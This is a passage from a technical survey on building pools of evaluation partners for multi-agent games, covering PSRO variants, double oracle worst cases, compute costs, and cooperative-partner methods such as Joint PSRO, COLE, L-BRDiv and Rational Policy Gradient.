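The behaviour bonus has the opposite effect. T and D are both unfamiliar moves, but playing T does not lower the payoff, so T joins the pool first for any positive λ₁. Depending on the solver, the next equilibrium may give T no weight. T then still counts as unfamiliar, and the search can return it repeatedly. As Yao and colleagues note, this bonus compares a candidate only with the current mixture, not with the rest of the pool.

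### Why a larger gamescape can mean a worse pool

Yao and colleagues prove that enlarging the gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for reducing a population's exploitability. They argue that this is because policies are measured by their payoffs against opponents in the pool, while exploitability depends on the worst-case opponent in the whole game.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates both halves of the theorem. If the opponent's pool contains only Rock, each policy's row is a single number. A pool of Paper and Scissors has payoffs of 1 and −1, and its gamescape is the whole range between them. A pool with one policy that chooses at random has a gamescape of a single point, 0. The pool with the larger gamescape is worse, because every mixture of Paper and Scissors loses at least 1/3 to some opponent, while nobody can exploit the random policy. Adding Rock to Paper and Scissors leaves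 the gamescape unchanged, since Rock's payoff against Rock is 0, which is already in the range. But it reduces the pool's guaranteed loss from 1/3 to 0.

The theorem compares pools in general, but a pool that only grows can't become more exploitable in this sense. The practical risk during PSRO is therefore wasting rounds on policies that enlarge the gamescape without making the pool harder to exploit.

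The alternative that Yao and colleagues propose is to enlarge the policy hull, H(Π), which is the set of policies that mixtures of the pool can produce. It doesn't depend on the opponents. The new policy maximises

u(π, σ) + λ · min_{π′ ∈ H(Π)} dist(π, π′)

The distance is the average difference (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the two policies' action probabilities in the situations that arise when π plays a fixed opponent. A pool whose hull contains another pool's hull can't have higher population exploitability. Yao and colleagues also prove that when their algorithm converges, it has found an equilibrium of the full game, and they report that on a range of games it produced significantly less exploitable policies than earlier PSRO variants did.

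The argument for a larger hull is that it is more likely to contain an equilibrium, so the aim is still equilibrium coverage. By that standard, neither D nor T improves a pool of Rock, Paper and Scissors, but the distance bonus would add T, and then D if the bonus is large enough to make up for D's losses. An evaluator might want both, but the bonus would add them for their new behavior, which often doesn't matter. For example, in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, 1,024 policies follow a fixed list of moves whatever the partner does. Each lies outside the hull of the others, so the bonus could add all of them, even though the best response to each is to defect in every round. Methods that select teammates by the best response each teammate requires avoid this problem, and the section on cooperation covers them.

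### Telling a revealing partner from a useless one

Yao and colleagues object that rewarding a larger gamescape can train a policy to lose, because losing badly is one way to get unusual payoffs. They suspect this is why Liu and colleagues switch on the response bonus only after training for payoff and behaviour. Liu and colleagues say that the bonus pushes a policy towards worse payoffs when it starts from a bad point. For an evaluation, though, a partner that loses to every other partner in the pool may still be useful, as D is.

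A bonus for unusual payoffs also attracts partners that lose and reveal nothing. Suppose the five-strategy game had a sixth option, F, which forfeits and loses 1 to everything else. The pool contains Rock, Paper and Scissors, λ₂ is 1, and there is no behaviour bonus. D's total is −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25, so D would join if F didn't exist. But F's total is −1 + 3 = 2, so F joins first. D's payoffs are now fairly close to those of a mixture of the old policies and F, so its squared distance from the gamescape falls to 0.19, its total drops below zero, and it never joins. The evaluator ends up with a partner that every agent beats by the same margin.

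A small behaviour bonus solves the problem in this example. T's moves are unfamiliar and don't lower its payoff, so T joins after F for any positive λ₁. Once T is in the pool, D's win over T makes D's row very different from the others, raising its squared distance to 1.7, so D joins too. This is a better argument for combining the two bonuses than the small gains in the hump game. In a real game, though, a vast number of policies are unfamiliar, and the search may go through a great many before it finds one that makes a partner like D stand out.

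## How many partners a pool needs and what compute allows

In some games, a single policy gives a pool full equilibrium coverage, but PSRO adds a vast number of others before finding it. The evaluator has to spend compute on every policy PSRO adds, including those the finished pool doesn't need.

### One good policy, a million rounds

Zhang and Sandholm (2024) prove this in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* with the bigger-number game. Two players each pick a whole number from 0 to n − 1. Equal numbers are a draw. Otherwise, the player with the bigger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is one more than the other number. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick n − 1.

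Suppose double oracle starts from 0. The best response is 1, which earns 2 points, while any bigger number would earn only 1. With 0 and 1 in the pool, the pool's equilibrium puts all its weight on 1, so the next best response is 2. The loop adds one number at a time and reaches the full game's equilibrium only after adding every number. If it stops before adding n − 1, every mixture of the pool loses by more than 1 point on average to some policy.

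The rules of such a game can be short even if n is huge. The players enter their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. The game only has to track who is ahead and whether the numbers could still end up exactly one apart. The number of game states grows in proportion to the number of digits, k, while the number of policies is 2^k. With 20 digits, double oracle needs 1,048,575 rounds when starting from 0. That would take 12 days at one second per round, or about 2,900 years if each round needed a day of training. If both players start from random numbers, double oracle still needs at least a third of those rounds on average.

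This result doesn't depend on how the program breaks ties, because every equilibrium and best response along the way is unique. For tree-form games, where each situation can arise in only one way, Zhang and Sandholm have to assume that an adversary picks the starting policies and breaks every tie to prolong the run. In their zero-sum tree-form example, one player keeps adding policies that tie for best response but gain nothing over its current mixture, and the run lasts at least 2^(k−1) rounds. A program that rejected such policies would avoid this long run, but not the one in the bigger-number game. Whether rejecting them guarantees a fast finish in all zero-sum tree-form games is an open question.

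Some versions of double oracle guarantee a modest number of rounds in tree-form games. But *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) shows that one of them, extensive-form double oracle, can still need exponential computation in the worst case, because the algorithm halves its error tolerance at each new stage and each halving quadruples the work.

In other games, accepting a small error can make the pool much smaller. Zhang and Sandholm describe a game in which one player tries to guess the other's string of k binary digits. An exact equilibrium needs all 2^k strings, but the exploitability of a pool of t strings is roughly proportional to 1/t, so a few dozen strings may be enough to keep the error small.

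### What a solver can't see from inside the pool

No meta-strategy solver can speed up the bigger-number game. If m is the biggest number in a mixture, m + 1 is a better reply than anything higher, because it earns an extra point whenever the opponent plays m. In other games, different weights on the same pool would lead to the equilibrium quickly, but the payoffs inside the pool aren't enough to identify those weights.

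In their paper on Global PSRO, Zhang and colleagues prove that for every N and every solver that computes its mixture only from the pool's own payoff table, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N policies in which the loop either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding all N. Such solvers include Nash equilibrium, α-Rank, equal weights and projected replicator dynamics. The result holds even with a perfect oracle.

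The proof builds the game around the solver:

1. The solver picks its mixture over the policies that exist so far.
2. The proof adds a policy that beats all the existing ones and is the best response to this mixture, but not to any earlier mixture.
3. These steps repeat until there are N policies. The last one beats all the others, so it is the equilibrium, and the loop can't find it any sooner.

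Sometimes a policy already in the pool exploits the solver's mixture well enough that the proof doesn't require a new policy. The loop then adds a duplicate, and if this continues forever, the loop never converges.

A second theorem shows that in some of these games the solver causes the slowness. Let S be the number of policies that have weight in the equilibrium, where S is odd. For each solver, Zhang and colleagues construct a game that is as slow as before for that solver, but that another solver finishes within min(S + 2, N − 1) rounds. With N = 100 policies and S = 1, that means 3 rounds instead of 99. The faster solver spends two rounds building a pool of three policies, then mixes those three so that the equilibrium policies are the best responses. Choosing these mixtures requires the payoffs of the full game, so the faster solver can't be used in practice.

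### Choosing the partner that improves the pool most

Global PSRO tries to get some of that information by testing several candidates before adding one. Each round works like this:

1. Form a set of mixtures over the pool, 16 in the experiments. One comes from an ordinary solver, and the rest are random.
2. Train a response to each mixture, using one network that takes the mixture as an extra input.
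3. For each response, estimate what the pool's population exploitability would be if it joined. An algorithm adjusts the weights on the enlarged pool to make it hard to exploit, while an attacker trains against the changing mixture.
4. Add the response with the lowest estimate, together with the attacker trained against its pool.

The estimates are noisy, and a candidate can look good by luck even if the adjusted mixture hardly uses it. The method therefore penalises candidates that get little weight.

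With a perfect oracle, Zhang and colleagues prove that Global PSRO gets through some of their slow games in an expected number of additions of at most

2 + 2S / (1 − (1 − c)^(K−1))

K is the number of mixtures per round, and c is a lower bound on the chance that a random mixture has a given missing equilibrium policy as its best response. If c is 0.01, K is 16 and S is 1, the bound is about 16 additions. But c depends on the game and could be much smaller. In the bigger-number game, c is zero for most of the run, so Global PSRO would have to add every number too.

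The main experiment used 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game. Every method got the same number of simulated steps. The table shows estimated population exploitability, averaged over the two players.

| Method | After 19.2 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |
| PSRO, Nash equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.193 |
| PSRO, α-Rank | 0.459 | 0.178 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.230 |
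| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.191 |
| Diversity bonus of Yao and colleagues, equal weights | 0.554 | 0.149 |
| NeuPL, Nash equilibrium | 0.337 | 0.142 |
| NeuPL, α-Rank | 0.244 | 0.132 |

Anytime PSRO trains a response against the pool's least exploitable mixture, without measuring how much that response would improve the pool. NeuPL (neural population learning) stores the whole pool in one network.

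Global PSRO's final lead is large compared with the variation across four runs. It also had the lowest exploitability in Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and a smaller Goofspiel. In Kuhn poker, the smallest game, an ordinary Nash solver did about as well or slightly better. Picking a candidate at random instead of by its estimate removed much of the benefit. The comparison somewhat favours Global PSRO because it scores every method on the quantity that Global PSRO is designed to minimise.

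Global PSRO's reliance on population exploitability also limits its usefulness for evaluation. In the five-strategy game from the section on PSRO, a pool of Rock, Paper and Scissors already has a population exploitability of zero. No candidate can lower it further, so the measure gives no reason to add D, the weak partner that exposes T.

### Why real games may be kinder

The slow games above were deliberately constructed. Zhang and Sandholm note that double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds to find strong play, even in very large games. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top hypothesis may partly explain this. If cycles are common among mediocre policies and rare among strong ones, a pool needs fewer partners as it improves.

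Czarnecki and colleagues sort policies into "Nash clusters". They find the Nash equilibrium of a payoff table that spreads weight most evenly across policies, and put every policy with weight into the top cluster. They then remove those policies and repeat the process to form the next cluster, until no policies remain. Earlier clusters contain more skilled policies, and a cluster's size indicates how many policies at that level counter one another.

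For most games, "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" used about 1,000 agents made from standard search algorithms, varying the search depth and random seed and including some agents that tried to lose. In games that people play, such as Connect Four and Go on a 3 × 3 board, the clusters were largest at middle skill levels and small at both ends. In Colonel Blotto, the clusters kept growing as skill increased, so an evaluator can't assume the same shape in games about dividing resources. The sample is also tiny, since noughts and crosses alone has more than 10^567 strategies that behave differently.

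Data from human players show a similar shape. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in over 10,000 records of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), and *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found no clusters much larger than 50 in online chess games.

Cluster sizes matter for training because, if a pool contains a whole cluster, any policy that beats every member of the pool provably belongs to a higher cluster. Czarnecki and colleagues tested the effect of pool size by starting with the weakest agents and repeatedly replacing the oldest with the weakest agent that beat the pool on average. Small pools kept cycling, but pools above a critical size reached the strongest agents in almost all the games that people play.

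In chess, about 50 partners may be enough for an agent in training to keep improving at any skill level. For evaluation, the number depends on whom the tested agent will meet. It may need few partners if it will meet only experts, but if it will meet average players, it needs partners from the middle skill levels, where strategies vary most. Covering ten skill levels in chess could take up to 500 partners if each level has a cluster of 50.

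Cluster size also doesn't indicate how many levels there are. In the bigger-number game, every cluster contains exactly one number, but there are very many levels, and double oracle has to climb through all of them. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that a good starting point, such as a policy that imitates people, lets training begin at a higher level. This saves rounds, but the pool then lacks the weak partners that the skipped rounds would have produced.

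The clusters also don't identify revealing partners. In the five-strategy game, Rock, Paper, Scissors and T form the top cluster, and D is alone at the bottom even though it is the only strategy that beats T. A pool could therefore contain the whole top cluster and still have no partner that beats T.

### What a pool of K partners costs

A pool of K partners takes about K training runs. In a symmetric two-player game, the pool also has K(K − 1)/2 pairings to simulate. The next table assumes one million matches per training run, 2,000 matches per pairing, and a 10-million-parameter network for each partner, stored at 4 bytes per parameter.

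| Partners | Training matches | Pairings | Matches to fill the table | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 million | 45 | 0.09 million | 0.4 GB |
| 50 | 50 million | 1,225 | 2.5 million | 2 GB |
| 200 | 200 million | 19,900 | 40 million | 8 GB |
| 1,000 | 1,000 million | 499,500 | 999 million | 40 GB |

Under these assumptions, training takes more compute than estimating the payoff table until the pool has about 1,000 partners. In 13-card Goofspiel, Zhang and colleagues also used most of their steps for training: 2.4 million to train each policy and 120,000 to estimate its payoffs. At that rate, the largest budget in their experiment is enough for about 60 policies.

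If a language model writes the partners as programs, each partner takes only a few model calls and some test matches, so filling the payoff table can become the largest use of compute with a much smaller pool. With three or more players, this may be true for any kind of partner. Small networks and programs need little storage, but 50 separate language models, each with 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes per parameter, take up 700 GB.

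Most of this computation is done only once, but each new tested agent has to play all K partners. With 200 partners and 2,000 matches against each, that takes 400,000 matches.

### Training several partners at once

Ordinary PSRO trains its policies one after another, because each one is trained against an equilibrium that includes the policy before it. If training one policy takes a day, training 50 partners takes 50 days, however many computers are available.

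*Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) trains several policies at once, arranged in levels. Each trains against the equilibrium of the finished policies and the unfinished ones below it. When the lowest unfinished policy stops improving, the program freezes it and starts a new one at the top. The lowest unfinished policy always faces opponents that no longer change, so with a perfect oracle the method adds the same policies as double oracle and has the same convergence guarantee and worst case.

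The higher levels start training early, but part of that training is against opponents that will change. McAleer and colleagues therefore expect the speed-up to be smaller than the number of parallel workers. In Leduc poker with three workers, the pipeline reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as a simpler method in which all three trained against the same equilibrium. The pipeline also won 71 per cent of its matches against the existing programs for Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree of about 10^50 positions.

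Deep cognitive hierarchies, the parallel method that Lanctot and colleagues tested, needs a separate worker for every level from the start and never freezes a level. When McAleer and colleagues ran it, changes at the low levels kept disrupting the higher ones, and the method rarely converged unless the learning rate decreased over time.

The pipeline saves calendar time but may increase total computation. An evaluator with spare computers might still prefer the simpler method for some rounds because it produces several versions of the same partner from different random seeds.

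### Saving simulations and sharing networks

In *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022) remove the payoff table from the training loop. While a new policy trains, its opponent uses information from the training matches to keep adjusting its weights on the pool, making the new policy's task harder. Zhou and colleagues report that this method was 50 times faster than existing PSRO methods in Kuhn and Leduc poker and needed a tenth of the data, with similar exploitability.

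Letting the opponent adjust changes which partner joins the pool. With Rock and Paper in the pool, ordinary double oracle adds Scissors, which lowers population exploitability from 2/3 to 0. The policy that does best against an opponent free to reweight Rock and Paper plays Paper two thirds of the time and Scissors one third, and adding it lowers exploitability only to 2/9. Training against an adjusting opponent can therefore require more policies in some games, even if each takes less data. An evaluator would also have to fill in the payoff table afterwards to find duplicates or calculate Nash weights.

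To save time, Zhou and colleagues continue training from the previous policy instead of starting from scratch, so successive partners may inherit the same habits.

NeuPL keeps all the policies in one network, with an extra input that selects which policy to play. The partners don't each have to relearn basic skills, and storage hardly grows with the pool. Sharing a network seems to help most when there is little compute. In the Goofspiel experiment, NeuPL was clearly less exploitable than ordinary PSRO with the same solver at the smallest compute budget. With α-Rank as the solver, NeuPL's exploitability was 0.244 and PSRO's was 0.459. At the largest budget the scores were 0.132 and 0.178, a difference within the variation between runs.

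But if the shared part of the network represents a situation wrongly, the error may affect every partner. Further training can also change how the older partners play, so an evaluator should save a frozen copy of the network before scoring any agents.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each partner has quirks that raise or lower the tested agent's score by a random amount, and that the amounts for any two partners have a correlation of r. Averaging over K partners then reduces the noise as much as averaging over

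K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

independent ones. With 64 partners and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 5, and no number of extra partners can raise it above 5. Nobody has measured r for a NeuPL pool in the work described here, so this figure only illustrates the risk. Training a few partners from scratch, with a different network, would help an evaluator to check whether the shared pool gives a misleading score.

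### The AlphaStar league

The best-known large partner pool is the "league" of current and past agents used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar beat top human players in 2019. Bighashdel and colleagues describe it as inspired by PSRO, though McAleer and colleagues note that its training was not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium.

The league included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. Czarnecki and colleagues interpret them as a way to cover the different styles of play around the current skill level. They also mention exploiters as an example of how training can produce weak policies that still meet their goal, since an exploiter can beat its target and still be easy for others to beat.

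That makes exploiters promising evaluation partners. In the five-strategy game, an exploiter trained against T alone would find D immediately, but one trained against Rock, Paper or Scissors would find only another of those three. The choice of targets therefore matters as much as the method.

The league doesn't show how many partners would cover StarCraft II. Perez Nieves and colleagues needed fewer than 50 of 888 AlphaStar policies for low exploitability, but they measured it only against those 888. Czarnecki and colleagues calculate that ten minutes of such a game allows a cycle of at least 2^36,000 strategies. People would hardly ever play most of those strategies, but human players found ways to exploit OpenAI Five, which reached expert level at the video game Dota 2 through self-play.

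### What more compute can fix

More matches reduce the noise in the payoff table, while longer training, restarts and extra rounds can find partners that the search has missed. Training partners separately makes them less likely to share a flaw. The evaluator can check whether extra matches are helping by watching the error bars, extra restarts by watching their success rate, and extra rounds by watching the pool's exploitability.

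In the bigger-number game, adding compute works in theory but is impractical, because each extra digit doubles the number of rounds. Doubling the budget therefore allows only one more digit. A better starting policy would help far more.

More compute doesn't add a missing partner if the objective excludes it, as PSRO's objective excludes D in the five-strategy game. It also doesn't determine which equilibrium should set the partners' weights in the Stag Hunt, or how a partner should act in situations it never encounters in training.

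An evaluator with a fixed compute budget may therefore want to stop PSRO before using all of it. In the Goofspiel experiment, PSRO with α-Rank had an estimated exploitability of 0.170 after 96 million steps and 0.178 after 153.6 million. The last 57.6 million steps brought no measurable improvement. Those steps would have been enough for more than 20 runs training partners that PSRO leaves out, such as exploiters of individual agents or deliberately weak players.

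## Pools for games in which partners can cooperate

When players can gain by cooperating, an evaluator wants to know whether the tested agent will cooperate with a partner that rewards cooperation and protect itself from one that doesn't. PSRO may never produce a partner that rewards cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows why if every round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. A match then lasts ten rounds on average, and neither player can know which round will be the last.

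The uncertain ending makes cooperation easier to sustain. In a match of exactly ten rounds, the best reply to tit-for-tat includes defecting in round ten. With an uncertain ending, a player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperating gains 2 points immediately, but gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round. That round takes place 90 per cent of the time, so the average loss is 2.7 points. Cooperating throughout earns 30 points on average, and no other policy does better against tit-for-tat.

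### A pool seeded with a random policy

Lanctot and colleagues started PSRO from a policy that chooses every action at random. In this game, constant defection earns an average of 30 points against that policy, compared with 22.5 for a second random player, so PSRO adds constant defection to the pool.

Defecting always earns more within a round, and it doesn't reduce later payoffs because neither of the two partners now in the pool reacts to past moves. Constant defection is therefore a best response to every mixture of the two, and the loop stops, even with a perfect oracle and unlimited compute. Nash equilibrium, α-Rank, equal weights and projected replicator dynamics may weight the two partners differently, but they all lead to the same best response.

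A tie could let a reciprocating partner into the pool by accident. Suppose the solver puts all the weight on constant defection. A policy that defects first and then copies its partner's last move will also defect in every round, so it earns the same 10 points. An oracle might return this policy, and a program that accepts ties would add it. But if the random policy keeps any weight, the copying policy earns strictly less than constant defection, because it cooperates after the random partner does. Projected replicator dynamics prevents the tie because its floor keeps some weight on the random policy.

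Muller and colleagues describe PSRO as starting from "randomly-generated policies", but a policy generated at random need not choose its moves at random. For example, there are eight simple rules that specify a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection, and two of them copy the partner's last move. An evaluator who draws eight of these rules at random, with replacement, has a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one that copies.

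### Adding tit-for-tat to the seed

Suppose the evaluator adds tit-for-tat by hand. On average, the meta-game between tit-for-tat and constant defection has the same totals as the ten-round version in the section on α-Rank. The table lists the row player's total first.

| | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **Always defect** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to use tit-for-tat, and another for both to always defect. There is also an unstable mixed equilibrium in which each plays tit-for-tat with probability 1/17. If tit-for-tat becomes slightly more common than that, it earns more than always defecting and keeps spreading.

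The choice of solver now affects whether the loop adds another partner. A solver that returns mutual defection gives no weight to tit-for-tat, so the next partner gains nothing by cooperating and the loop stops. With equal weights on tit-for-tat, constant defection and the random policy, no policy that ignores history averages more than 18.2 points. Grim trigger, which cooperates until its partner first defects and then always defects, averages 22.1. The best response must therefore react to history, and the loop will add a new partner that does.

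The seed determines whether the pool contains any reciprocating partners, but those partners affect the final score only if the chosen equilibrium gives them weight. If all the weight is on tit-for-tat, an agent that plays tit-for-tat scores 30 and one that always defects scores 14. If all the weight is on constant defection, the first scores 9 and the second 10, so the ranking reverses. α-Rank with a finite α favours mutual tit-for-tat here, though in the Stag Hunt it favoured the less rewarding outcome.

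### When a best response repeats a convention

The loop can also get stuck when the players have no conflict of interest. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road, and both get 1 point if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. If the pool starts with a partner that drives on the left, the best response is to drive on the left. Neither driver can gain by switching sides alone, so the loop stops. The pool then has only partners that drive on the left, and an agent that can't drive on the right would get a perfect score with them.

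Bighashdel and colleagues call this overfitting to one equilibrium. They suggest that PSRO could find all the equilibria of the meta-game and train a response to each, though they leave open how to divide the compute among the responses. This would help once the pool contained both conventions, but if the pool contains only left-hand drivers, there is only one equilibrium to find.

Running the search from several random starting points is a simple remedy. If left and right are equally likely, ten independent runs have only about a 1 in 500 chance of missing one of them. But in larger games some conventions are much easier to learn than others, and Rahman and colleagues point out that methods relying on random seeds can't guarantee enough variety.

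### Joint PSRO

*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) describes Joint PSRO, in which the solver can coordinate the players' policies. Ordinary PSRO draws each player's policy from a separate mixture, whereas Joint PSRO uses one distribution σ over combinations of policies, such as a coin toss between "both left" and "both right".

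It has two versions. The first uses coarse correlated equilibria, which the section on Nash equilibrium introduced, and trains one response per player against the other players' overall mixture. In the driving game, that mixture is half left and half right, so the response gets 1/2 on average whichever side it picks. The second version uses correlated equilibria, in which no player can gain by deviating even after learning which policy to play. It trains a separate response for each policy πₚ that player p might be told to play, by maximising

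Σ σ(π₋ₚ | πₚ) Gₚ(π′, π₋ₚ)

over new policies π′, where Gₚ is player p's payoff and π₋ₚ stands for the other players' policies. In the driving game, it trains one response to partners who drive on the left and another to partners who drive on the right. This keeps the conventions apart, which is what an evaluator needs.

Marris and colleagues prove that each version of joint PSRO converges to its own type of equilibrium in the full game, though convergence may take exponential time. The proof is similar to the one for double oracle. In the prisoner's dilemma with a random seed, however, joint PSRO can converge to mutual defection, which is also a correlated equilibrium, so coordinating the partners doesn't create one that reciprocates.

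A game usually has many correlated equilibria, so the solver also needs a rule for choosing one. Marris and colleagues propose maximising the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ σ(a)², which spreads the weight as evenly as the equilibrium conditions allow. The result is unique, and standard quadratic programming can find it. In the driving game, however, this rule gives equal weight to all four combinations, so the drivers choose different sides half the time. This is still an equilibrium because neither driver can do better by changing only their own choice. Maximising the players' total payoff would avoid the mismatches, but it leaves many solutions tied. Marris and colleagues found that the loop may then stall unless the solver picks among the ties at random.

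Tests of joint PSRO on several small games used exact best responses and payoffs. Trade Comm is a common-payoff game in which two players must find matching policies to agree on a trade. Every solver that returned a true coarse correlated equilibrium reached the highest possible payoff in this game, while traditional solvers such as equal weights and α-Rank did not. Joint PSRO also reached the highest possible total payoff in Sheriff, a negotiation game between a smuggler and an official who may accept bribes.

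These results show that the loop can find a convention that works well, but not how many it finds. One successful way of agreeing on trades is enough for the top score in Trade Comm, but a tested agent might meet partners that use a different one.

### Training against partners that are hard to cooperate with

Other methods aim to train an agent that can cooperate with strangers, and they generate a pool of partners in the process. *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses "cooperative incompatibility", in which a new policy's average reward with the pool can keep rising during training even though the policy still fails with some members.

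Their framework, COLE, draws an arrow from each policy to the other policy with which it earns the most. A policy with many incoming arrows is a popular partner. If average rewards rise but the arrows keep pointing to old policies, the new ones aren't helping the others to cooperate. COLE therefore trains each new policy s to maximise

E_{p∼φ}[w(s, p)] + α w(s, s)

where w is the average reward of a pair and φ gives more weight to partners that cooperate badly with the rest of the pool. The second term, whose size α sets, rewards playing well with a copy of itself. To calculate φ, COLE uses the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a group's success among its members according to what each adds.

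Li and colleagues tested COLE in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen to prepare and deliver meals together. They compared it with four other training methods by pairing the best agents from all five. The table gives each method's average reward when paired with the others. The version of COLE shown spent a quarter of its training playing with itself.

| Kitchen | COLE | Best of the other methods |
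|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 212.8 | 209.8 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 178.8 | 179.8 |
| Coordination Ring | 166.3 | 158.8 |
| Forced Coordination | 86.4 | 70.3 |
| Counter Circuit | 105.8 | 76.7 |

COLE clearly leads in the last two kitchens, but the scores depend heavily on which other methods are in the group. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a version of COLE that never played with itself. In Forced Coordination, the rival method MEP averaged 79.3 in that group and 38.0 in the group above, although the two groups apparently differ only in the version of COLE.

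*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) reports that the 130 participants in a follow-up experiment preferred COLE's agents to the alternatives on several subjective measures. This is encouraging for anyone building a teammate, but COLE's policies may be too accommodating as test partners. If a partner adapts to whatever the tested agent does, an agent with rigid habits can still get a high score. Evaluators may find φ more useful because it identifies partners that others find hard to work with.

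### Looking for partners that need different responses

Rahman and colleagues search directly for partners that need different best responses. They target the minimum coverage set from the first section, which contains a best response to every possible teammate and would no longer do so if any policy were removed. The method trains K pairs at once, each consisting of a teammate and an agent policy meant to be the best response to it. Let R(i, j) be the reward when agent policy i plays with teammate j.

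Earlier methods, including one called BRDiv (best-response diversity), reward each pair for playing well together and penalise it for playing well with members of other pairs. In a simple form, they maximise

Σᵢ R(i, i) − α Σ_{i≠j} R(i, j)

where α is a fixed penalty. One of Rahman and colleagues' test games shows why this can fail. Two players move to the corners of a grid, and their shared reward depends on which corners they reach.

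| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **C** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **D** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

A complete pool needs one teammate for each corner, because the best response to each teammate is to go to that teammate's corner. With these four pairs, the rewards within pairs add up to 36 and those between pairs to 48, so the objective is 36 − 48α. A pool with two copies of the A pair and two of the B pair gets 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive α, so no penalty makes the complete pool the best.

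Rahman and colleagues replace the penalty with constraints. Their algorithm, L-BRDiv, maximises Σᵢ R(i, i) subject to

R(i, i) ≥ R(j, i) + τ and R(i, i) ≥ R(i, j) + τ for all i ≠ j

where τ is a small positive number. The first constraint says that agent policy i must suit teammate i better than any other agent policy does. The second says that it must do better with teammate i than with any other teammate. Two copies of the A pair break both constraints, while the four different corners satisfy them as long as τ is no more than 2. During training, L-BRDiv adjusts a separate weight for each constraint, raising it when the policies violate that constraint.

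Rahman and colleagues compared L-BRDiv with BRDiv and a similar method called LIPO on four small games whose minimum coverage sets they knew.

| Game | Members of the minimum coverage set | Found by L-BRDiv | Found by BRDiv and LIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated matrix game | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Corners, with a reward only for meeting | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Corners, with the rewards above | 4 | 4 | Fewer than 4 |
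| Foraging for three objects | 6 | 4 or 5 | Fewer than L-BRDiv |

In the foraging game, players must collect objects together, and each of the six possible orders is a convention. L-BRDiv found five of the six orders in three runs and four in the remaining run. In three of the four games, agents trained with its teammates scored significantly higher when paired with hand-written teammates they had not trained with. In the simpler corner game, BRDiv did slightly better, though within the margin of error.

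This method comes closest to response coverage of those discussed so far, because it evaluates a partner by what the tested agent has to do differently. Payoff-based diversity measures can reward a partner for losing in a new way, and behavioural measures can reward an inconsequential change in behaviour. In games where the minimum coverage set is known, the evaluator can also count how many of its members the pool is missing.

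In larger games, the set can be far too big to cover. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, a partner might defect for ten rounds, then cooperate for good if the agent's first ten moves matched a particular list, and otherwise always defect. The agent loses at most 6.5 points on average by making the required moves, but it can then defect against a permanent cooperator, which gains it about 14. There are 1,024 such lists, each requiring a different opening, so complete coverage would take 1,024 partners of this kind alone. The evaluator therefore has to decide which partners are plausible. L-BRDiv can't do this because it looks for K teammates that allow high rewards, however odd their conventions.

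### When partners sabotage the game

Rewarding pairs for playing badly with outsiders has the side effect of encouraging sabotage, because the easiest way for an agent to do badly with outsiders is to ruin the game whenever it recognises one. Researchers call this self-sabotage because the agent loses as much as the outsider does.

In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) use a small common-payoff game to explain the problem. In the version below, which has the same features, the tested agent chooses a row, the partner chooses a column, and both get the number shown.

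| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A search for the partner that most reduces the agent's reward will always choose E. The agent can't learn anything from E, because A and B do equally badly with it. D is more informative for an agent that plays A, because the agent could have earned 1 by playing B.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore require every partner to be rational, meaning that its policy is a best response to at least one policy the other player could use. This rules out E, since C or D always earns more than E, but allows D, which is the best response to B. An agent that chooses A and B with equal probability then earns at least 1/2 on average against any rational partner.

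It is hard to enforce this condition directly when the policies are neural networks. Lauffer and colleagues' algorithm, Rational Policy Gradient or RPG, does it with a helper called a manipulator. In a search for a partner that exposes a weakness in a fixed agent, each update works like this:

1. The partner plays with the manipulator and takes a few trial learning steps towards a higher reward for itself.
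2. The updated partner plays with the agent, and the algorithm measures how badly the agent does.
3. The algorithm works out how a small change in the manipulator would have changed what the partner learned, and adjusts the manipulator to make the agent do worse.
4. The partner takes a real learning step with the adjusted manipulator.

In the small game, the manipulator learns to play B, so the partner learns to play D. The partner trains only to increase its own reward, and only the manipulator trains to make the agent do worse. A small share of the partner's training reward comes from matches with the agent, so that the partner has some experience with the agent before the test. After training, the evaluator discards the manipulator and keeps the partner.

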